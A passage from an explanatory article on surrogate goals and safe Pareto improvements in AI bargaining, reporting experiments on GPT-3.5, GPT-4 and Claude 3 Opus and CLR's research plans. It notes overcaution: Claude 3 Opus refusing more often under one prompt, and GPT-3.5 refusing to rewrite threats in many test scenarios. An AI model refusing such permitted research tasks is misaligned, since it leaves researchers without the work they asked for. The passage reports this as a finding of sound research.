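A surrogate goal works only if the agent responds to the harmless threat just as it would to the real one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could do this in 101 scenarios, most of which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers then corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its business directory. It threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours or, in the surrogate version, to burn the same amount.

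The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which trained the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones. The third used three separate prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The fourth was the same, except that the researchers trained a model specifically to do the rewriting.

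The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a well-designed surrogate goal should behave normally in these. It shouldn't, for example, campaign against an artist who burns banknotes as a protest.

| Method | How closely responses to the two threats matched | Typical change in the chance of acting to save money when there was no threat |
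|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much less closely than with the other methods | Just over 5 percentage points, or more than 10 if the model couldn't reason in writing first |
| Fine-tuning | Most closely | About 9 percentage points |
| Three steps | Almost as closely as with fine-tuning | 1 to 5 percentage points |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects because it changes the model's behaviour only when it detects a surrogate threat. Neither this method nor fine-tuning had much effect on scores in tests of general ability. The simple prompt noticeably lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model more often refused to answer.

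These results show that a surrogate goal is feasible, but not that it would deflect threats. No agent in the experiment had to choose which threat to make. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real target might respond to negative advertising with its own advertising campaign, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The researchers also had to adjust their prompts to get useful behaviour. At first, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made it trivial to match their responses. Others gave in even to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

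The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, using only GPT-3.5. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models would probably follow the three steps more reliably, but they might also be more likely to detect that burning money does the user no harm.

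### Why a threatener might not cooperate

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent really cares about it. Bob has a reason to pretend, since an agent that only claimed to care could let her burn the money without conceding anything to her. With the three-step method, Alice could inspect the code and confirm that the model responds only to the rewritten threat. She would still have to trust the rewriting model not to make her threats sound weaker than they are. DiGiovanni suggests that a larger discount could compensate her for any remaining doubt.

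Alice might also overlook or ignore the surrogate goal. If Bob's agent treats both threats alike, this leaves him no worse off than before. But Bob may have made his agent give in to real threats less often to encourage her to switch. Suppose it now refuses five in ten threats to advertise, instead of three. If Alice keeps threatening to advertise, Bob's expected losses from the advertising rise from $300 to $500 per threat, although his agent also concedes less often. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the version that treats both threats equally, partly because they expected that version to be harder to implement.

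Oesterheld has also raised a problem with the theory, which DiGiovanni calls the justification gap. An SPI may be better for everyone than some default way of bargaining, but that alone doesn't justify choosing it over every other alternative. Bob gains by adding a surrogate goal if his agent would otherwise respond to threats in the usual way. But if Alice would stop making threats once she knew that his agent always refused them, he might do even better by committing to refuse.

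A renegotiation clause partly avoids the problem because an agent can add it to whatever program it would have chosen, including one that refuses all threats. Oesterheld suggests that an agent adopt a surrogate goal before deciding on its other commitments. The agent then cares about threats against the surrogate goal when it makes those commitments, so it has a reason to be careful. If an agent instead sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later protect it, it has less reason to moderate them.

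### Would capable agents do this anyway?

AI systems capable of starting a catastrophic conflict may also be capable of inventing SPIs. DiGiovanni thinks they would probably use SPIs without any special effort by people, but doesn't think this is close to certain. Systems that are good at other things may not reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and a conflict could break out before anyone has put an SPI in place.

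People or early AI systems could also rule out SPIs by accident. For example, the agents bound by their careless boards might think of the lottery the next day but be unable to agree to it. A rule against changing an AI system's values could likewise block a surrogate goal. An early commitment can also remove the other side's incentive to take part, for instance by making clear that an agent will demand more from anyone who accepts a clause.

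CLR's 2026 research agenda, which DiGiovanni wrote, includes plans to test current models for such mistakes. The researchers would check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or fail to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help. They would also check whether models understand what an SPI is, and whether they gather relevant information before making a high-stakes commitment. They plan to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. They also want to see whether models do better after reading material about SPIs.

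The agenda contains only a preliminary example of such a test. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. CLR expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and doesn't know how well the results will apply to future systems. If the tests prove uninformative, it plans to concentrate on theory and on preparing AI assistants to help with the research.

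CLR also plans to ask AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort, for example by checking new commitments against a list of known risks. It considers this less controversial than asking them to implement SPIs now. But keeping SPIs possible may not be enough. If counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence, a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments, so developers couldn't safely wait to add one until a conflict seemed likely.
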